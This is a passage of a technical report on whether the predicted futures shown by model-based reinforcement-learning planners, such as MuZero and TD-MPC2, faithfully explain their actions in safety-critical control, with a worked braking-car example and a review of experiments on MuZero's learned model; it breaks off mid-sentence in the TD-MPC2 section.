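# Agents That Plan with a Learned Model: Do Their Explanations Match Their Behaviour in Safety-Critical Control?

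## Planning with a learned model, and three ways its explanation can fail

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them) learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to decide what to do. The main alternative is an agent that chooses actions directly from its observations, without predicting their results. Researchers have built agents that plan with predictions for board games, robots and cars, among other things. They often say these agents are easier to inspect, because an engineer can display the futures that the agent compared before acting and offer them as the reason for the action. Whether that is the real reason matters much more in a car than in a board game, because people will use the explanation to decide whether to trust the car and what to repair after a crash.

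Running a model ahead of events is an old idea. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces it to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that living things carry working models of the world in their minds, and to Richard Sutton's Dyna, a 1990 design that learned a model from experience and planned with it in the same loop. Control engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1950s, according to Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The newer systems differ in that they learn their models, according to Dawid and LeCun's *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023).

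### The parts of the agent

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. For a car approaching an obstacle, it is the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. An *action* is something the car can do next, such as braking or steering. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, a number that the designers set up to be high when things go well. (Control engineers usually count *costs* instead, where low is good, but the mathematics is the same apart from the sign.) The agent should collect as much reward as it can over time, which may mean accepting less now.

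A *policy* is a function, now usually a neural network, that maps a situation directly to an action or to probabilities over actions. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a state. A *learned model*, or *world model*, is a network or program, fitted to data, that predicts what follows from an action. In a lecture at Brown University, LeCun described it as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action (Brown University, 2026). The model approximates p(s′ | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Repeatedly feeding the model its own output produces a *rollout*, a predicted sequence of future states.

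*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety literature, distinguishes between a value function, which reduces the whole future to one number, and a model, whose predictions a person can follow step by step. Much of the case for inspecting planners depends on this distinction.

The agent rarely observes the state itself. A camera produces a large grid of pixels, and a network compresses them into a *latent state*, a list of numbers with no built-in human meaning. Many learned models predict only the next latent state. People cannot tell by reading this list whether it still represents the obstacle, and Wang and colleagues warn that the compression can hide a hazard or merge it with something harmless. Some models, called value-equivalent, keep only what helps predict rewards and good moves, and do not reconstruct what the agent saw.

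### Choosing an action

LeCun's 2022 paper is a proposal for a whole architecture, most of it unbuilt at the time, and it contains a clear description of the planning loop. He gives the agent two modes. In Mode-1 a policy produces the action in one pass. Mode-2 is planning, and goes like this:

1. A perception network turns the latest observation into an estimate of the current state.
2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions, say the next 20.
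3. The learned model predicts the state that follows the first action, then the state after the second, and so on to the end of the sequence.
4. A cost function scores each predicted state, and the planner adds up the scores.
5. The planner changes the sequence to bring the total down and returns to step 3, until it settles on a sequence with a low cost.
6. The agent carries out the first action of that sequence (or the first few), observes the result, and starts again from step 1.

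Control engineers know this loop as *model predictive control*. Step 5 allows many search methods. The simplest samples a thousand random sequences, scores them all and keeps the best one. This works only for short plans, because with five possible actions and 20 steps there are about 95 trillion sequences. For longer plans, designers add a *policy prior*, which is a learned policy's suggestion that steers which actions the planner examines, and a learned value function at the end of the rollout, which estimates the value of everything after it. LeCun's design includes both. His planner trains a policy to imitate its results, and that policy can then supply a starting point for the next plan, while a trainable "critic" estimates future costs. These two learned networks can determine which action is chosen without their influence showing in the predicted futures.

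*Decision-time planning* is planning at the moment of acting. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a computation that outputs a single action for the current state, after which the agent usually discards the intermediate estimates. In *background planning*, the agent uses rollouts only in training, to improve a stored value function or policy, and later acts by consulting what it stored. The two can perform about equally well, but for explanation they differ sharply, because a decision-time planner computes its rollouts before it acts, while a policy trained by background planning acts without consulting the model. Any predicted future shown beside that policy's action was therefore generated separately and played no part in the decision. It may still be informative, since, as Wang and colleagues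 point out, the policy can retain regularities and biases from the imagined experience.

### Why a planner should be easier to inspect

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) gives the fullest version of the argument. It concerns an older type of planner, whose model is a list of hand-written rules stating what each action requires and what it changes. By long-standing convention, such a model contains "axioms, not advice", meaning that it describes what is possible and the planner chooses what to do. A user can therefore understand the model without knowing how the planner works.

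"Explainable Planning" lists six questions that people ask a planner. It suggests that the first, "Why did you do that?", may often conceal the second, "why didn't you do something else (that I would have done)?" The others ask why the plan is safer or cheaper than the questioner's own, why something is impossible, why the agent needs a new plan now, and why it doesn't. The paper answers the second question by comparing two plans rather than translating the algorithm into English. Its method runs the original plan up to the point of disagreement, inserts the user's action, lets the planner continue from there, and compares the new plan's cost with the original's.

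In one example from Fox and colleagues, two rovers collect samples and images. The planner's schedule lasts 53.0 time units and has Rover0 taking a rock sample at a certain waypoint. To explain why Rover1 doesn't take the sample instead, they delete Rover0's action from the options and plan again. The new schedule lasts 63.0, so the answer is that using Rover1 makes the schedule ten units longer. They are rightly not quite satisfied with this answer, because Rover1 does everything in the new plan and a user will want to know why. When they force the planner to use Rover0 for something, it produces a plan of the same length that includes a pointless trip. When they require Rover0 to do something useful other than take that sample, the planner finds no plan. The reason is in the problem description. Rover0 can't reach the waypoint with the soil, and only Rover1 carries the camera needed for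 the picture.

A policy alone might assign a 3% probability to Rover1 taking the sample, but it does not predict what would have happened next. LeCun (2026) writes in *World Models*, a set of lecture slides, that an agent that maps states to actions has "no way to imagine the effect of actions". A planner explicitly represents the rejected alternative, its predicted outcome and its score, so an engineer can compare them with the chosen option.

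LeCun is more interested in control than in explanation. If an agent acts by minimising an explicit cost, a designer can change its behaviour by changing the cost. In his 2022 proposal, the total cost is C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), where the intrinsic cost IC(s) is a weighted sum of hard-wired terms that training cannot alter, and TC(s) is the learned critic. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) adds "guardrail" terms that the planner applies to every state along the predicted trajectory, and he wants systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". For example, to keep a robot arm away from people, the designer adds a large cost for any predicted state with the arm near a person, and the search avoids action sequences that lead to such states. A *safety filter* has a similar purpose, but it checks each action after the agent proposes it and replaces the action if it predicts an unavoidable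 failure. Both methods rely on predicted states, so the guardrail cannot protect a person whom the prediction leaves out.

Less of this carries over when the model is a neural network. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an online essay about the 2022 paper, argues that interpretability becomes much easier with such an agent, provided that people can understand the hidden states of its world model. That is a large assumption, because the good answer about the rovers came from reading the rules, and a latent state contains no written statement that Rover0 cannot reach the soil. An explanation can still compare scores, but Fox and colleagues say that a bare difference in a planner's internal heuristic values is no explanation unless someone translates it into a quantity that means something to the user.

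In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, a survey by researchers at Ericsson, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) argue that modern reasoning systems can hardly count as explainable just because they are symbolic. The first expert systems printed the chain of rules behind each conclusion, and users still could not see what the system was trying to achieve or how it went about it. A long list of rollouts can leave users with the same problem. A planner that can be inspected therefore contains the raw material for an explanation, but a particular explanation made from it can still fail in at least three ways.

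### A car that brakes too late

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and is 45 m from a stationary obstacle. Its planner compares braking in a straight line with swerving into the next lane, which carries a penalty. The model uses a braking deceleration of 5 m/s². Stopping distance is v²/2a, so the model predicts a stop after 400/10 = 40 m, with 5 m to spare. The planner chooses to brake, and the display in the car reads "braking: predicted stop 5 m before obstacle". But the road is wet and the true deceleration is 4 m/s². The car needs 400/8 = 50 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s.

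The display described the computation accurately but was wrong about the road. Whether this counts as a good explanation depends on whether we want it to be accurate about the computation or about the road.

An explanation has *causal faithfulness* if the factors it cites produced the action, so that changing them changes the action. An engineer can test this by replacing the 40 m inside the planner with 50 m and running the choice again. If the car now swerves, the predicted distance was the reason it braked. A second car might compute the same rollout and show the same message, but have a policy prior that favours braking so heavily that the search never examines the swerve. The same edit would not change this car's action, because it would brake whatever the predicted distance was. Its explanation is unfaithful, and would be even on a dry road where every figure in it was true.

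*Model accuracy* is how closely the model's predictions match what happens in the world, and the first car fails here. How large an error must be to cause harm depends on the decision. Any true deceleration above 4.44 m/s² would have stopped the car in time, so a 10% shortfall was harmless but a 20% shortfall caused a collision. Wang and colleagues call an error "decision-critical" when it changes a relation that matters for safety, such as which plans are feasible or which of them ranks as safest. They propose testing for such errors rather than treating all prediction errors as equally important.

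Conversely, a model can be wrong about the world and still rank the options correctly. Alver and Precup call a model "performance-resembling" if any policy that does at least as well as another in the model also does at least as well in reality. An agent with such a model may choose very well, but its explanations can still be full of false numbers, and observers won't be able to tell this from its good behaviour.

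*Plan adherence* is the degree to which the agent later carries out the plan it showed. The display showed the car stopping in a straight line, but under model predictive control the car is committed only to the first action of that plan. Suppose it keeps measuring its speed and distance correctly and replans continuously, but never revises its predicted deceleration of 5 m/s². The predicted margin is 5 m at the start. After one second it is 1.4 m, because the car has slowed less than the model predicted. After about a second and a half it is zero, with the obstacle 20 m away and the car still doing 14 m/s. From then on the model predicts a collision if the car keeps braking, so the planner may well switch to the swerve. A passenger who believed the display, or a remote supervisor who had approved the plan, would then get a different manoeuvre from the one shown.

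Here the broken plan results from the inaccurate model, but dropping the plan would have been right if a cyclist had appeared. Fox and colleagues treat a departure from the plan as something to explain in its own right. In their other worked example, an underwater vehicle inspecting a site detects at about time 215 that there is no passage between two waypoints. Its plan relied on that passage at time 401. The monitoring software could flag the failure early and identify the fact that had changed because it had a list of every fact the plan depended on, which a planner with a latent model lacks unless someone builds one.

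### How prediction errors add up

The braking model made one prediction from one wrong constant. A rollout chains many predictions, each starting from the output of the last, and we can work out how large the error can get.

Suppose that, for every state and action, the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions over next states is at most ε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. With ε = 0.01, an event with a true probability of 30% has a predicted probability between 29% and 31%. Suppose also that the agent knows its starting state and the reward function, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the plan is H steps long.

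After one step the predicted distribution is off by at most ε. In the second step there are two sources of error. The model starts from a distribution that is already off by up to ε, and passing two distributions through the same dynamics cannot push them further apart, so this contributes at most ε. Then the model adds a fresh error of at most ε. That makes 2ε, and by the same reasoning tε after t steps. Because no reward exceeds 1, the expected reward at that point is also off by at most tε. The first reward comes from the known starting state and carries no error. Adding up all H of them gives

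0 + ε + 2ε + … + (H − 1)ε = εH(H − 1)/2.

For ε = 0.01 and H = 20, the error is at most 1.9 out of a possible total of 20. At 40 steps it is at most 7.8 out of 40, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the maximum error. Two 20-step plans may each be off by 1.9 in opposite directions, so a contrastive explanation that ranks plan A above plan B is guaranteed to have the order right only if the predicted gap is larger than 3.8.

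This bound is a worst case, and most rollouts will do better, but it is less reassuring than it looks. The car's model predicts exact positions, and total variation treats any two different positions as completely different, however close they are. The model's ε is therefore 1, and the bound is useless. The car's position error in metres is half the difference in deceleration times the square of the time: 0.5 m after one second and 4.5 m after three. Engineers who work with continuous motion need a different kind of bound.

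A more serious problem is that ε must hold for every state and action in the plan, but developers usually measure an average over recorded data. That average can understate the error in the chosen plan because, as Wang and colleagues observe, optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If 100 candidate plans are all truly worth 10, and the model's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the planner will pick the highest score, which will be about 12.5 on average. The explanation then overstates the chosen plan's worth by about a quarter, even though none of the individual predictions was biased. The problem is worse when the search moves *out of distribution*, into situations unlike the model's training data, where the errors can be any size.

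### Ways of testing an explanation

The crudest test is to remove the search and let the policy prior act alone. If the agent performs just as well, its rollouts can hardly be the reason for its performance. A large drop in performance shows that planning matters in general, but not whether a displayed rollout produced the action shown with it.

That requires editing what the explanation cites and watching the action, as with the 40 m and the 50 m above. This is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one part of a system or its input to see what depends on it. The edit has to change the quantity the agent uses, not just the wording of the displayed message. With a latent state, the engineer first has to find where the obstacle's distance is encoded in a long list of numbers. A common tool for this is the *probe*, a small classifier trained to read specific information from a network's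 internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the agent may not use it, so the intervention is still needed. However, an edited latent state may be unlike any the network has produced, in which case the agent's response is weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

Checking a model's accuracy means comparing its predictions with outcomes. The best way to do this is in a *closed loop*, a test in which the system's own actions determine what it observes next, because replaying recorded data doesn't show where the planner's actions would have led. In the real world, though, we can observe only the outcome of the action taken. A claim that swerving would have been worse can be tested only in a simulator, which then needs checking too. Wang and colleagues separate evidence about the model's predictions, the planner's rankings, executed behaviour and long-term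 operation, and insist that success at one of these levels does not imply success at another. For instance, completing a finite benchmark without collisions does not prove that the model represents every relevant hazard.

User studies measure something else, which is what people take from the explanation. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability? …*, call a plan explicable if it is close to what the observer expects, and predictable if the observer can tell from its beginning how it will continue. A plan can be explicable but hard to predict, because the observer may expect several plans, and a robot may do something odd whose ending is obvious. Both properties depend on the observer's idea of the agent, and Chakraborti and colleagues note that a plan can have either one even when the observer is wrong about the agent's goal. So when participants in a study find an explanation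 clear and correctly guess the next move, that is evidence about plan adherence and about the participants. It is not evidence of causal faithfulness, because the second car, which would have braked regardless, would also do very well in such a study.

The last kind of test is formal proof, which covers every case within stated limits instead of a sample. For the braking car, a one-line proof shows that a car at 20 m/s stops within 45 m if its deceleration is at least 4.45 m/s². The proof is still valid on the wet road, but the deceleration there is only 4 m/s², so its condition isn't met and the car hits the obstacle.

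## MuZero: searching a tree of imagined game states

MuZero is a program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without access to their rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues presented it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) as a successor to AlphaZero. AlphaZero already played the three board games at superhuman strength but relied on a perfect simulator of their rules, which MuZero replaces with a learned model. MuZero matched AlphaZero on the board games, and in Atari its median score was 2,041% on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%.

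Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of imagined futures. The tree looks like an explanation because it records which moves the search tried, how often, and how well each turned out in the model. However, MuZero's designers wanted playing strength and did not offer the tree as an explanation. This report later covers a transit-routing system that uses a tree of this kind to answer users' questions.

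### Three networks

The *representation network* h turns recent observations (in Go, the last eight board positions; in Atari, the last 32 screens and actions) into a latent state s⁰. The *dynamics network* g takes a latent state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward r and the next latent state. The *prediction network* f takes any latent state and outputs a policy p, with a probability for each action, and a value v. In symbols:

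s⁰ = h(observations)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation network runs once per move. After that, the dynamics network works from its own output and receives nothing more from the game.

For training, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the first observation, and feeds the actions from the recording into the dynamics network for K = 5 steps. At each step it compares its predictions with targets from the recording:

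loss = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + a penalty on large network weights

Here u is the reward from the game. The value target z is the final result in a board game; in Atari it is the next ten rewards plus an estimate of everything after them. The policy target π is the share of visits each action received when MuZero searched at that point in the recorded game. So the policy learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from a better policy.

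This loss does not compare a latent state with the observation that followed. As Schrittwieser and colleagues write, "the agent can invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate. AlphaZero's search used a simulator to determine which moves were legal and when the game was over. MuZero receives the list of legal moves only for the real position at the root of its tree, so deeper down its search can include illegal moves or continue after the game has ended.

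### How the search picks a move

The method is *Monte Carlo tree search*. The root of the tree is the current position, each branch is an action, and each node below the root is an imagined latent state. The search adds one node at a time, in rounds known as simulations. MuZero runs 800 of them per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation goes like this:

1. Starting from the root, the search follows the highest-scoring action at each node until it reaches an action that it has not tried before.
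2. The dynamics network predicts the reward and the new latent state, and the prediction network supplies a policy and a value for that state. The policy becomes the policy prior for the new node's actions.
3. The search adds up the predicted rewards along the path and the value at its end, and uses the total to update the average value of every action on the path. It also adds one to each action's visit count.

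The score in step 1 is

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average value of action a so far, P(a) its prior, N(a) its number of visits, and N the number of visits to all actions at that node. The second term is a bonus for actions that the prior favours and the search has rarely visited. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly, reaching about 1.29 after 800 visits. Before using Q, MuZero rescales it so that the lowest value found in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. A displayed value of 0.6 is therefore not a probability of winning, and it can change because the search has found something terrible in another branch.

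Suppose that a position offers two actions and the search has visited each of them 10 times. Action A has a value of 0.5 and a prior of 0.9. Action B has a value of 0.6 and a prior of 0.1. With c = 1.25, the factor that multiplies the prior is 1.25 × √20 / 11 ≈ 0.51, so the scores are

A: 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.51 ≈ 0.96

B: 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.51 ≈ 0.65

The search examines A next, although the model gives B a higher value. If neither value changes, the search will examine A 35 times in a row before returning to B.

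MuZero chooses its move by visit counts, not by values. In the simplest setting, it picks each action with a probability equal to its share of the visits. If the search stops after 50 visits, action A has 40 and action B has 10, so MuZero plays A four times out of five. If the search continues with the same fixed values, B catches up after about 400 visits, and after 800 it leads by roughly 495 to 305. The model's value estimates stay the same throughout, but the action MuZero is more likely to play depends on when the search stops.

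The search examined A at this step because of A's prior, so "40 visits against 10" does not mean that the model predicted A would turn out better. The test of causal faithfulness is to change the prior and run the step again. With a prior of 0.5 for each action, the scores are about 0.75 for A and 0.85 for B, and the search examines B.

The result in this example follows from how MuZero selects actions. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that AlphaZero's selection rule, which MuZero inherited, approximately finds the policy with the highest estimated value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes this policy as the one that makes the scores of all actions equal, and visit shares approach it as the number of simulations grows. According to *Variance-Aware Prior-Based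 Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025), the rule began as a heuristic, and this theory justified it only later. Visit counts (N) are therefore a compromise between the search's value estimates (Q) and the prior (P). Displaying P, Q and N separately would at least let an engineer see whether the estimates or the prior had decided the move.

### What the model has to get right

MuZero's model is meant to be *value equivalent*, which means that planning with it should give the same values as planning with the real game, even if it gets other details wrong. For example, in a game that ends after one move, the left door might lead to a red room worth 5 points and the right door to a blue room worth 3. If a model predicts a green room worth 5 behind the left door, it gets the colour wrong, but a planner that uses it will still go left. The explanation "I went left to reach the green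 room" would then be false about the world, even though the choice was correct.

The formal definition comes from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It uses the *Bellman operator* of a policy π, which takes any function v that assigns numbers to states and looks one step ahead:

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

Here the policy chooses the action A, the model determines the next state S′, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 (MuZero uses 0.997 in Atari). Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of functions if this calculation gives the same answer in both models for every policy and function in those sets. With small sets, many models qualify, including some that are very wrong about the world. As the sets grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true model is left.

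*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) leaves more room for a useful but inaccurate model by requiring only that the model give each policy its correct long-run value. Many models can pass this test even when it covers every policy, and planning perfectly in any of them yields a policy that is optimal in the real environment. The same guarantee holds if the test covers only the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. But it fails if even one of these is left out, because that policy may be the only optimal one and the model may undervalue it.

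The 2021 paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on this kind of error. This does not guarantee that the error reaches zero, and MuZero trains on the games it plays, which do not come close to covering all deterministic policies.

### Taking the search away

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed the search from different parts of MuZero in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They tested each version on eight tasks, including two Atari games, a small version of Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and control of three simulated bodies, and scored it from 0% (an untrained policy) to 100% (full MuZero). The median score was 46.7% for a version that looked only one step ahead in training and acted from the policy prior, and 90.3% for one that searched fully in training but not at test time.

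Searching while acting therefore added only about ten points. Most of the benefit of planning had already passed into the policy during training, which is effectively background planning. In most of these tasks, an agent that presented its search tree as the reason for its success would be naming the wrong cause. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up and balancing a double pendulum, where search at test time helped a lot. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar difference between Go and Atari. In Go, their agent kept improving with up to ten seconds of search per move, a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, the gains were small and stopped at about 100 simulations.

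Hamrick and colleagues also tested a breadth-first search, which ignores the prior, tries all actions in turn and picks the one with the highest value. Performance collapsed even when they replaced the learned dynamics with the true simulator, so bad predictions of the next state cannot be the whole cause. In Sokoban, five steps of this search are enough to try each of the five actions once, and the agent then did much worse than the prior alone. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value network makes its largest errors on the states that follow unlikely actions. Those errors don't show up in an ordinary MuZero search because the prior keeps the search away from such actions.

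### Errors in the model

If search adds little at test time, the policy may already be too good to improve, or the model may be too inaccurate to support any improvement. He, Moerland and colleagues examined the second possibility in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023). They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a small spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic and fully visible, the setting that suits MuZero best.

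They first measured how well the model predicted rewards. For a given sequence of actions, they calculated the difference between the sum of discounted rewards that the model predicted and the sum that the real game gave. When the actions came from the agent's own behaviour, this error was close to zero over short horizons, but it grew steadily as the horizon approached the number of steps used in training (ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). We would expect some growth from the error bound for rollouts, but the error means that the model was not value equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data.

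Next, He and colleagues went through every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This is a problem for contrastive explanations, which explain why the agent didn't do something else. The alternative a user asks about is often an action the agent rarely takes, so the explanation depends on the model's least reliable predictions, even though its prediction for the chosen action may be fairly accurate.

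The same pattern appeared in tests that used a model from one stage of training to evaluate the agent's policy from another. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies the agent learned later. A model that undervalues a good policy won't lead the search to it, however long the search runs. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

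The last experiment tested planning itself. To isolate the contribution of the learned dynamics, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search. MuZero normally uses that network to estimate the value of a new node. Their version instead took random actions from the node inside the model and added up the predicted rewards. They ran this search with the policy prior and with a uniform prior over actions, then repeated both with the true model.

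| | Uniform prior, learned model | Policy prior, learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some extent, far worse than with the true model | Beats the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Beats the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations, never beats the prior alone |

Even where planning beat the prior, the gain was small compared with what the true model allowed. Despite the result in the last row, planning does help MuZero in Breakout. With its value network, the complete agent did substantially better than its prior in all three games throughout training. Random continuations are a crude way of judging a position in Breakout, because a player who moves at random soon loses the ball. In the other two games, removing the prior hurt the learned model more than the true one. This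 did not happen in Breakout, so some of the failure there may come from the search method. The experiment does show that imagined rewards are not enough on their own to choose good moves. The complete agent must rely heavily on its value network, which provides no imagined future to inspect.

He and colleagues also found out why the prior helps so much. In Cart Pole, prediction errors were smaller along the paths the search followed under the policy prior than under a uniform one. The prior saves time, as it did in AlphaZero, but it also keeps the search where the model is more accurate. This complicates the faithfulness test suggested above. If an engineer flattens the prior to see whether the move changes, the search also reaches states where the model is unreliable. A changed move could then mean that the prior was the reason for the original choice, or that the new search relied on bad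 predictions. Running the altered search with a true simulator as well would help to distinguish these explanations, but a true simulator is usually unavailable outside games.

### Looking at the imagined states

These experiments measured rewards and values, while two other groups looked at the latent states themselves. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained agents on Cart Pole and on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The car's real state is its position and speed, and some of their agents had latent states of only four numbers, so they could plot the latent states against the real ones. The network had recovered much of the real state without being trained to do so. It had also distorted the real state, placing states of similar value close together and separating neighbouring states whose values were far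 apart.

Then they encoded one sequence of events in two ways. First they gave each real observation to the representation network, and then they encoded only the first observation and used the dynamics network to predict the later states. The two paths should have coincided, but in repeated runs they passed through completely different regions of the latent space. MuZero's loss has no term that keeps the two paths close. A probe trained on encodings of real observations may therefore fail on the imagined states in the tree, which make up the explanation.

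In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed attempt to read MuZero's latent states. They trained MuZero on 9x9 Go, Gomoku (in which the first player with five stones in a row wins), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They also added a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into a picture of the board or screen. In the board games, the decoded stones were accurate for the current position and the first few imagined moves, but blurry by about 20 moves. The Atari pictures were worse. Scores, ghosts and paddles blurred at later imagined steps, and beyond the five steps used in training, the imagined sequences drifted well away from the real ones.

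In Breakout, the decoder could not show the ball even for the current screen, before the model had imagined any future states. Yet the agent averaged about 359 points, which it could hardly have done without some information about the ball. The decoder probably failed to recover the ball because it covers only a few pixels and so contributes little to the decoder's training error. An object's absence from a decoded picture is therefore weak evidence that the agent has ignored it.

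Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with MuZero, so its loss also helped to shape the latent states it was decoding. For the Atari games, they gave that loss a weight of 25 and added a term that pulls imagined states towards the encodings of real ones. With a weight of 15 or less, the Breakout pictures were mostly wrong. Playing strength changed little overall (359 points against 383 without the decoder in Breakout, and a higher score in Ms. Pacman), so the extra training seems a reasonable way to get pictures that people can read. But a standard MuZero, trained without the decoder, would probably be harder to read.

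The decoded Gomoku tree is the closest thing to a MuZero explanation that a person can look at. Some of its nodes show sensible positions. In others, the search has placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after Black has already won, and the images blur. In one branch, White completes five in a row after Black's win, which has no meaning under the rules, yet the predicted value barely changed and still favoured Black. Over 500 games, value predictions stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves past the end of the game. A viewer who saw that branch might well think the agent had misunderstood Gomoku, but the impossible stones did not harm its choice of move.

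Guei and colleagues propose that bad predictions do so little damage because the search averages the values of all the imagined positions below an action. When some values are too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel. In Go, average values over 15 or 30 imagined steps were much more accurate than single predictions. In Gomoku the errors levelled off, and in Pong averaging made little difference. They argue mathematically that the search still converges on the best action if the average error shrinks towards zero as simulations accumulate. Averaging does not remove errors that are consistently too high or consistently too low, so the argument holds only when errors scatter around the true value.

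Their last experiment suggests that both cases occur. Larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where the agent was already nearly perfect. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations. Explanations of a tree search usually show the most visited line of play. That line is only one of hundreds that contributed to the average behind the move, and it may be inaccurate even when the average is sound.

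### Choosing well with a wrong model

One could reply that MuZero wins its games, so its model must be good enough, whether or not the imagined boards look right. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a model can be useful without predicting pixels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the approach a "task-relevant misspecification", in which the model stays correct about value even where it is wrong about observations. For example, de Vries and colleagues trained agents on MountainCar whose imagined states drifted away from the encoded ones, yet the agents still solved the task when they could see the real state only once every ten steps. In a single run, a version trained to keep the imagined and encoded states close together solved it while seeing the real state only once every 200 steps.

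The reply is largely right about choosing actions. The 2021 theorem of Grimm and colleagues proves that it can be true, and MuZero's results in Go show that it works in practice. But the theorem assumes that the model gives correct values for every deterministic policy, and He and colleagues found errors in the values even for the agent's own policy. MuZero's success therefore depends on the prior and the value network as well as on its model, and it may not continue in situations where the prior favours the wrong actions.

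Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that losses of MuZero's type can favour the wrong model when the model is random. For example, if an action is equally likely to lead to an outcome worth 0 or one worth 1, a model that produces both outcomes with the right odds gets an extra penalty of 0.25, the variance of its own predictions, while a model that always predicts one outcome worth 0.5 gets none. MuZero avoids this problem because its dynamics network is deterministic, and Voelcker and colleagues proved that a deterministic model can still give correct values one step ahead. But its imagined state then has to represent an average of the possible outcomes. In a car, a manoeuvre with a one-in-ten chance of a crash could appear in the tree as a single future with a slightly lower value and no crash.

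The reply also ignores the purpose of the explanation. The prior, values and visit counts behind a move may be enough for an engineer debugging the search. But a passenger or an accident investigator wants to know what the agent expected to happen on the road, and value equivalence doesn't require the model to contain that information.

Value equivalence is also a problem for guardrail costs, which protect only what the model predicts. A model that is value equivalent in the 2021 sense may predict any behaviour for a feature that does not affect the reward, such as the background of an image. This saves effort in a game, but suppose that engineers train a car's model on a reward for speed and comfort, and later add a guardrail cost for passing too close to cyclists. The original training did not require the latent state to track cyclists, so the new cost may have nothing to act on, and engineers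 could not detect this from the car's good record under the old reward.

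## Robot controllers that score action sequences in a learned model

MuZero searches a tree of separate moves. A robot has no list of moves to branch on, because each motor can take any value within a range and a humanoid with fingers has dozens of motors. Many robot controllers therefore draw several hundred short action sequences at random, predict the result of each with a learned model, and draw the next batch close to the sequences that scored best. TD-MPC2 is a leading example of this kind of model predictive control. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) tested it on 104 simulated tasks, including a walking dog and a muscle-driven hand. It outperformed earlier methods in all four groups of tasks, using the same settings for every task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists robustness and reliable deployment as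 open problems.

### One control step

TD-MPC2 has an encoder, a dynamics network, a reward network, a value function (an ensemble of five networks) and a policy prior. At every control step it does the following:

1. The encoder turns the latest observation, usually joint positions and speeds, into a latent state of 512 numbers.
2. The planner assembles 512 candidate sequences of three actions each. The policy prior supplies 24 of them. The other 488 are random draws from a Gaussian distribution, which has a mean and a spread for every motor at every step.
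3. The dynamics network predicts the latent state after each action, and the reward network predicts the reward.
4. The planner adds up the three rewards and the value function's estimate for the end of the sequence.
5. The planner keeps the 64 best sequences, resets the mean and spread to their weighted average and spread, and returns to step 2. It does six rounds, or eight if an action consists of 20 or more numbers.
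6. The robot carries out a first action drawn from the final distribution. The planner shifts the rest of the plan forward by one step, uses it as the starting point for the next plan, and begins again with a new observation.

The score in step 4 is

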